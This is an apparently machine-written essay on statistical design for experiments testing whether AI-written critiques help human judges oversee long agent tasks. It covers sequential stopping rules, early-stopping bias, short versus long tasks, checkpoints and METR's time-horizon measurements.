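*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's method to a benchmark for AI models that work with images and text, using results for 206 models on about 14,400 examples. Stopping once a model's score was known to within 2.5 points either way used 80% fewer examples. A fixed sample of the same size would have been about as precise, so the saving comes mainly from accepting a less precise score.

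Arviv and colleagues' comparisons between models are a better test of early stopping. When two models differed by more than 2 points, stopping at the first significant result usually saved at least 60% of the examples. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, the comparison typically needed the full benchmark. A fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated 55% of the pairs, compared with 76% for their method.

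Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, estimate a new model's accuracy by betting against every possible value and keeping the values they can't yet reject. This produces a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true accuracy with 95% probability. They use earlier models' answers to predict which questions the new model will get right, and choose questions based on those predictions. In simulations with 500 questions, no selection method was best in every case, and random selection was often competitive. The intervals narrowed more slowly when the new model was unlike the earlier ones.

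Zhou and colleagues' method, SOLD, tests whether an updated model is better than, worse than or about the same as the old one. An automated judge first predicts the outcome for every prompt. SOLD then selects prompts one at a time for people to label, uses the labels to correct the predictions, and applies a betting-based statistical test to the corrected results.

SOLD has people label a prompt more often if its outcome could fall far below the automated judge's prediction, even when that is unlikely. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that only the new version answered correctly. If people mostly labeled prompts on which the judge was unsure, they would rarely label prompts like this one. Each label they did give would have to count for many others, and one surprise could wipe out the bettor's money. The researchers would have to make very small bets to avoid this, so evidence would build up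 slowly.

In simulations with 3,000 prompts, SOLD needed 23 to 159 labels per decision when the two versions gave the same answer to 85% of the prompts, and 128 to 1,535 when any of the answers could differ. Random labelling without the automated judge needed 2.45 times as many labels as SOLD on average, and random labelling with the judge's predictions needed 1.16 times as many. Most of the reduction therefore came from the predictions, and choosing which prompts to label added a little more. On a set of questions with human-marked answers, random labelling without the judge needed 2.39 times as many labels as SOLD. The automated judge agreed with people on 95% of those answers, much better than current results on long professional work.

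### From thousands of cheap items to 44 episodes

These savings may not carry over to oversight experiments. Arviv and colleagues first look at the results after 600 examples, when the normal approximation is reliable, but the hospital-style study would do so after only 22 episodes. Betting tests remain valid in small samples, but with about 13 discordant episodes they are unlikely to allow early stopping unless the effect is large.

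SOLD also needs a large pool of finished episodes to choose from. At $100 per agent run, 3,000 episodes would cost $300,000 before anyone judged them. An oversight experiment then needs two human judgements per episode to find out whether the conditions disagree. In the design where experts set reference verdicts only for disputed episodes, the $60,000 budget covers 64 episodes, about 19 of them disputed. Skipping the reference verdicts for half of the disputed episodes would save less than $6,000.

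Even on benchmarks, savings depend on how different the systems are. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 papers on cheaper evaluation in *Are We Testing Too Much?* and warned that comparing similar systems may require almost the full benchmark. They also noted that testing in stages can lengthen an evaluation, which matters more when each stage takes weeks.

### When verdicts arrive days apart

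An early look requires experts to set reference verdicts while the study is running, and some work will still be in progress at that point. If six more episodes are under way and the group pays for them, stopping saves 133 hours instead of 183. The researchers should decide beforehand how to include those late verdicts. They should also base the look on the first 22 episodes in a random order fixed in advance, because the first 22 that judges finish may be the easiest.

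Delays can make it hard to hold a look exactly halfway through a study. An alpha-spending plan, which Lan and DeMets introduced in 1983, specifies how much of the 5% false-alarm rate researchers may use by each stage. At each look, they calculate the threshold from the share of data collected so far. In a University of Washington example, a trial due to continue until 200 deaths has looks after 58, 110 and 200 deaths, with thresholds of 4.00, 2.81 and 1.97. Researchers should schedule looks by date or number of episodes, without seeing which condition is ahead.

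Judges also change during the study. They may need several episodes to learn how to use a critique, so an early analysis could miss a benefit that appears later. Or they may trust the critique at first and become more sceptical after it misleads them. Researchers can give each judge a few practice episodes and balance the conditions within each half of the study. They should also hide interim results from the judges and reference experts, who might otherwise change how they work. In clinical trials, an outside committee usually reviews interim results.

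### Early stopping exaggerates the effect

A study stops early only if its results so far look strong, and part of that strength is usually luck. In a simulation from *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, the true effect was 0.35 standard deviations and each study had up to ten analyses. The significant studies reported an average effect of 0.53. The average over all studies was 0.45, so including the non-significant ones reduced the overestimate but didn't remove it.

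The bias is large in the 44-episode study too. If the critique truly adds 23 points, studies that stop at episode 22 would report an average gain of about 34 points under Pocock's plan and 40 under O'Brien and Fleming's. The overestimate is larger under O'Brien and Fleming's plan because it requires a larger gain to stop at that point, which also makes early stops less common. Ordinary confidence intervals are also too narrow after an early stop. Statisticians have developed corrections, but researchers rarely use them.

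A group that only needs to know whether the critique helps can accept this. A hospital deciding whether the critique is worth its price needs a good estimate of how large the benefit is, and should usually judge all 44 episodes.

### Stopping one episode instead of the study

A sequential test can also stop a single episode. In *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026), an AI verifier scores an agent's trajectory after each step, and the method calculates how much more likely those scores would be in a failed run than in a successful one. If the ratio gets high enough, the method ends the run. A false alarm here means stopping a run that would have succeeded, and is not evidence about whether one oversight condition is better than another.

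On a set of mathematics problems, the method kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. When the researchers allowed a false-alarm rate of 30%, it ended failing runs after an average of 5.5 steps, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives. A 30% rate would be far too high for reference verdicts, because experts would wrongly reject almost a third of sound work.

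A lower rate requires more labelled trajectories. With the paper's settings and a 5% limit, the method needs at least 116 successful trajectories just to set its threshold. At $700 each for the agent run and reference verdict, these would cost $81,200, more than the whole budget. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred trajectories were enough for good results. Collecting that many is realistic for short problems with known answers but not for eight-hour tasks.

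Human judges who stop reading an episode at its first serious fault save time on that episode but still grade the same number of episodes. The stopping rule should be the same in every condition.

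## A few long episodes or many short subtasks

Even with the most economical designs so far, a $60,000 study of eight-hour tasks is likely to detect a gain only if it is at least 17 to 19 points. Researchers could instead have people judge much shorter subtasks. If each subtask costs $100 in all, including one judgement under each condition, the budget covers 600 of them. With 30% of the pairs discordant, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × √(0.3/600), or about 6 percentage points, compared with 23 points for 44 long episodes.

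If every cost shrinks in proportion to task length, $100 at the running example's prices pays for a task that would take a skilled person about 36 minutes. The agent run costs $7, the reference verdict $45 and the two judgements $24 each. The judges would work for about 190 hours in either study. The short study is more precise because it spreads those hours over 600 pieces of work, but it measures the critique's effect only on short work.

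### The break-even

Let δ (delta) be the difference between the critique's true effect on short tasks and its true effect on long ones. As an estimate of the long-task effect, the short study is wrong by δ plus its own sampling error. Its standard error is 2.2 points, so its mean squared error is 2.2² + δ². The long study's standard error is 8.3 points and it has no δ, so its mean squared error is 8.3². The two are equal when

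δ = √(8.3² − 2.2²) ≈ 8 points.

The short study therefore gives the better estimate of the effect on long work only if the effects on short and long tasks typically differ by less than about 8 points. Its confidence interval doesn't show whether they differ by more. If the critique adds 15 points on short tasks and 5 on long ones, the short study would typically report an interval of about 11 to 19 points. That interval contains the effect on short tasks but not the effect on long ones, which is what the hospital cares about.

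A larger budget also lowers the break-even, to 2.5 points at $600,000, because more data reduces sampling error but leaves δ unchanged. Short tasks are therefore most attractive to groups with little money.

Researchers can also choose a length in between. The table assumes that the effect changes by a fixed 2 or 4 points each time the task length halves. The last two columns give the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) in estimating the effect on eight-hour tasks.

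| Task length | Paired episodes | Standard error | Typical error, 2 points per halving | Typical error, 4 points per halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 minutes | 600 | 2.2 points | 7.8 points | 15.1 points |
| 1 hour | 356 | 2.9 points | 6.7 points | 12.3 points |
| 2 hours | 178 | 4.1 points | 5.7 points | 9.0 points |
| 4 hours | 89 | 5.8 points | 6.1 points | 7.1 points |
| 8 hours | 44 | 8.3 points | 8.3 points | 8.3 points |

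Under these assumptions, four-hour tasks are better than either extreme. The real change per halving is unknown and may not be constant. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 software tasks that METR had given to 26 AI models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily with length after that. If oversight follows the same pattern, which nobody has tested, results from five-minute tasks would carry over to 30-minute tasks much better than results from 30-minute tasks would to a day's work.

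### Why the effect may change with length

Some faults appear only when a judge compares two distant parts of the record. The hospital trajectory has 30 segments, which form 435 pairs, while a subtask of three segments has only three pairs. A critique that points to the right pair therefore saves the judge far more searching in the long trajectory. But the AI that writes the critique has to search the same 435 pairs, so critiques could instead help less on long work.

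Tasks built to fit a time limit also usually need much less context than work in the middle of a larger project (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*). In the paper's tests on tasks from METR's own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. A critique might help an outsider by supplying background that the hospital's own analysts already have. A short study with outside judges would then exaggerate the critique's value.

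Judges may also tire. Someone who reads for two hours could skim the last 40 minutes or rely more on the critique, and this wouldn't show up in ten-minute judgements with breaks between them. The size of this effect for agent trajectories is unknown.

Finally, some qualities belong to a piece of work as a whole. Every table in a report can be correct while the report answers the wrong question. The journalist Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that real tasks are connected to other tasks, that goals change along the way and that people may disagree about whether the result is good. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that researchers at Epoch AI tried six models on their own organisation's work. None met the standard expected of an employee, although two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's index of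 benchmark results. The Remote Labor Index judges whole freelance projects, and the best agent still fails most of them, although the top success rate has risen from 2.5% to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at 80% reliability, the task length extrapolated from benchmarks is 33 times what OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times what Google measured. The comparison combines different tasks and relies on a conversion between two benchmarks, so the exact ratios are doubtful.

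This evidence all concerns how well agents perform. An oversight experiment depends on whether the difference between two conditions changes, and that difference can stay the same even when performance levels change. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved over time at a similar rate on both. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human task times could change the estimated abilities of models by a factor of 2.3, while the estimated rate of progress changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

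Studies of AI's effect on people's work are closer to the question, but their results are mixed. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates that AI made developers 6% faster overall and 12% faster on tasks where they had predicted a large benefit, a modest gap, though METR considers these data unreliable. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* suggests that the effect in METR's earlier experiment could vary much more. If it varied between repeat studies as much as effects do in medical and economic trials, results could range from working times 55% shorter to 193% longer. This range is a warning rather than a measurement, because the assumed variation comes from other fields.

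A gap of 8 points between a short study and a long one could arise just because judges in the short study were under less time pressure. In the search model described earlier, the same aid added 12.5 points when judges had 30 minutes and 2.4 points when they had two hours. Researchers can avoid a gap caused by time pressure by piloting both lengths and setting time limits at which unaided judges miss a similar share of faults.

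### The case for short tasks

Long runs are expensive and vary a great deal. *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should look for small settings that still produce complex behaviour. In the paper's setting, an agent has to learn the preferences of an AI judge whose scoring rules are hidden, and it can request only a limited number of scores. Anthropic's Fable 5 did better than the other models with few scores, but it did not improve further when allowed the most scores, and finished about level with the older Opus 4.6. Finding such a pattern in day-long runs would take many of them, because the differences between runs could easily hide it. The result does not show whether the pattern also appears in day-long work.

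Short subtasks are also useful for isolating a mechanism of oversight. Researchers could plant one known fault in each subtask, then show some judges a critique that identifies it and others a critique that confidently points somewhere else. With 300 subtasks for each kind of critique, they could learn whether judges follow a wrong critique almost as readily as a right one. If judges do, a hospital has good reason to worry about long reports too, even if the exact rates differ.

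Researchers may also learn very little about long work from the long study. If the critique truly adds 10 points, a typical result from 44 episodes is an interval of −6 to 26 points, which would leave an unsure hospital still unsure. A slightly biased estimate can be more useful than an unbiased one this imprecise, and in that sense the short study is better below the break-even.

But short tasks aren't always cheap. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes timing engineers on 50 tasks that each take about an hour with AI help, at roughly $10,000 for every new model. Using experts in fields such as cybersecurity could cost ten times as much, or $2,000 per task. That is more than a paired eight-hour episode costs in the running example, although it covers doing the work rather than judging it. The $100 price depends on finding subtasks that an expert can judge in ten minutes.

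Subtasks can also be too easy. If nearly every judge is right with or without the critique, the study will show little gain, even if the critique would help a lot on harder work.

### Checkpoints within one episode

Short subtasks can be made by cutting up long episodes, but these may not be better than separate subtasks. Suppose researchers place 27 checkpoints in each eight-hour episode, one for every 18 minutes of human work, and ask for a verdict at each. The 44 episodes would give 1,188 pairs of verdicts, compared with 600 from separate subtasks.

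The verdicts are not independent, because all 27 checkpoints share one task, one agent run and the same two judges. In the hospital analysis, the agent drops the 600 patients early on, and every later table contains the same error. A judge who notices it will probably reject all the later checkpoints, and a judge who misses it will probably accept them. If the differences between the two conditions have a correlation of 0.3 within an episode, the clustering formula from the section on small studies gives

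27 / (1 + 26 × 0.3) = 3.1,

so the 27 checkpoints carry as much information as about three independent subtasks. Cutting the episode more finely barely helps, since even an unlimited number of checkpoints would be worth only 3.3. Across 44 episodes, the true standard error is 4.7 points. An analysis that ignored the correlation would report 1.6.

Three subtasks' worth of information per episode is still useful if checkpoint verdicts take little extra time, because the judge reads the whole trajectory anyway. But checkpoint verdicts measure whether judges recognise a fault at each stage, not whether they reach the right verdict on the finished work. Stopping 27 times may also make a judge read more carefully, which can change the final verdict.

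METR's task suite has the same kind of correlation between separate tasks. It includes families of similar tasks, such as making 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 crosswords, and a model that can do one can often do the other. Kwa and colleagues therefore give less weight to tasks from large families. They calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole families first, then tasks within them, then individual attempts. An oversight study that takes several subtasks from each episode should likewise resample whole episodes.

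### What happened when METR needed longer tasks

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure with 170 tasks, of which 66 take a person less than a minute and seven take eight hours. In early 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours.

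The interval was so wide because the suite contained few tasks that Opus 4.6 couldn't do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours. More short tasks would not have solved this, because a model that completes nearly all one-hour tasks will complete nearly all of another hundred, which reveals little about where it starts to fail.

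Long tasks are hard to add to a task suite, partly because human baselines are expensive. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would agree to attempt a task that takes several weeks. Even in the suite that Nguyen and Fithian studied, experts' estimates had to replace measured human times for 29% of the tasks.

In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers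 scored. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, although METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

In an oversight study, experts would also have to supply the reference verdicts for open-ended tasks, but a program can supply them for long tasks with checkable answers.

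### One task for everyone

METR's fixed-task pilot of November 2026 used a single programming problem rather than a broad suite. Every participant worked on it for eight hours with either an older or a newer AI model, so differences between tasks could not add noise. Fixing the task also prevented participants from choosing different kinds of task when they could use AI agents, as some people had done in METR's developer study.

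The result applies only to that task. The newer model might be especially good at making training scripts faster but no better at statistical analysis, and adding participants would not reveal this.

For oversight, the equivalent is to have many people judge the same episode. After $700 is spent on one agent run and its reference verdict, the rest of the budget covers 183 judgements, or 91 per condition. With accuracy near 50%, the minimum detectable effect is about 21 percentage points, hardly better than the 23 points from 44 episodes. That budget also excludes the cost of recruiting and training 182 more judges. The gain is small because a single accept-or-reject verdict contains little information. METR's pilot had a more informative outcome, since the speed of the script could improve throughout the eight hours.

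The fixed-episode study provides much weaker evidence about other episodes. Suppose the critique's effect varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the radiology example. Its standard error for episodes in general is then √(7.4² + 20²), or about 21 points, compared with 8.3 for the study with 44 episodes. A fixed episode is better suited to a question about one recurring job, such as a monthly report that a hospital's agent always prepares in the same way.

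### Many short tasks and a few long ones

A mixed design uses short subtasks for precision and long episodes to check how well the short-subtask results hold on longer work. For example, $12,000 pays for 120 short subtasks, with a standard error of 5.0 points, and $47,180 pays for 35 long episodes, with a standard error of 9.3 points.

The gap δ, the difference between the two estimates, has a standard error of 10.5 points, so the study could detect only gaps of about 29 points or more. It could reveal a critique that works well on short tasks and does serious harm on long ones, but it could not measure an ordinary gap of 8 points.

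Adding the estimated gap back to the short-task result just reproduces the long-task result. To gain precision, researchers have to assume something about the size of the gap. The simplest method is to average the short and long estimates, which is reasonable if the gap is probably moderate and could go in either direction. The table shows the typical error in estimating the effect on long work.

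| Typical gap between short and long work | 600 short subtasks | 44 long episodes | Average of 120 short and 35 long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 4.6 points | 8.3 points | 5.6 points |
| 8 points | 8.3 points | 8.3 points | 6.6 points |
| 16 points | 16.2 points | 8.3 points | 9.6 points |

At the break-even point, the mixed design is better than either pure design. Elsewhere it is somewhat worse than the better of the two, but it avoids the 16-point error of relying on short tasks when the gap is large. This makes it a sensible default for a group that doesn't know how big the gap is.

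The researchers should choose the weights before they see the results, and also report the short and long estimates separately. If they expect a gap of about 8 points, the two estimates should differ by more than 26 points in only about 5% of studies. A larger difference suggests that the gap is bigger than they assumed, so the long episodes should count for more. The short subtasks should involve the same kind of work and the same judges as the long episodes, so that length is the main difference. No judge should see a subtask cut from an episode that they will later judge in full.

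METR combines broad and narrow evidence less formally. To assess Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and added a few of its own tests, including an open-ended research task that ends in a written report. Three weeks later, METR (2026) used five tasks in its own testing of Claude Opus 5.5, emphasizing long, difficult work. METR had ten business days of access to each model. Experts had to weigh the different kinds of evidence by judgement because there was no common scale for averaging them.

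Short tasks can also help researchers decide what to test on long ones. A group with three candidate critiques could compare them on 150 short subtasks for about $18,600, with a standard error of 4.5 points for the difference between any two. The remaining money would pay for 30 long episodes to compare the best critique with no critique. The smallest gain that comparison could detect would be about 28 points, compared with 23 if the group had picked one critique in advance and spent all the money on testing it. The extra step is worthwhile if the critiques probably differ a lot and the one that works best on short tasks is also likely to work best on long ones.
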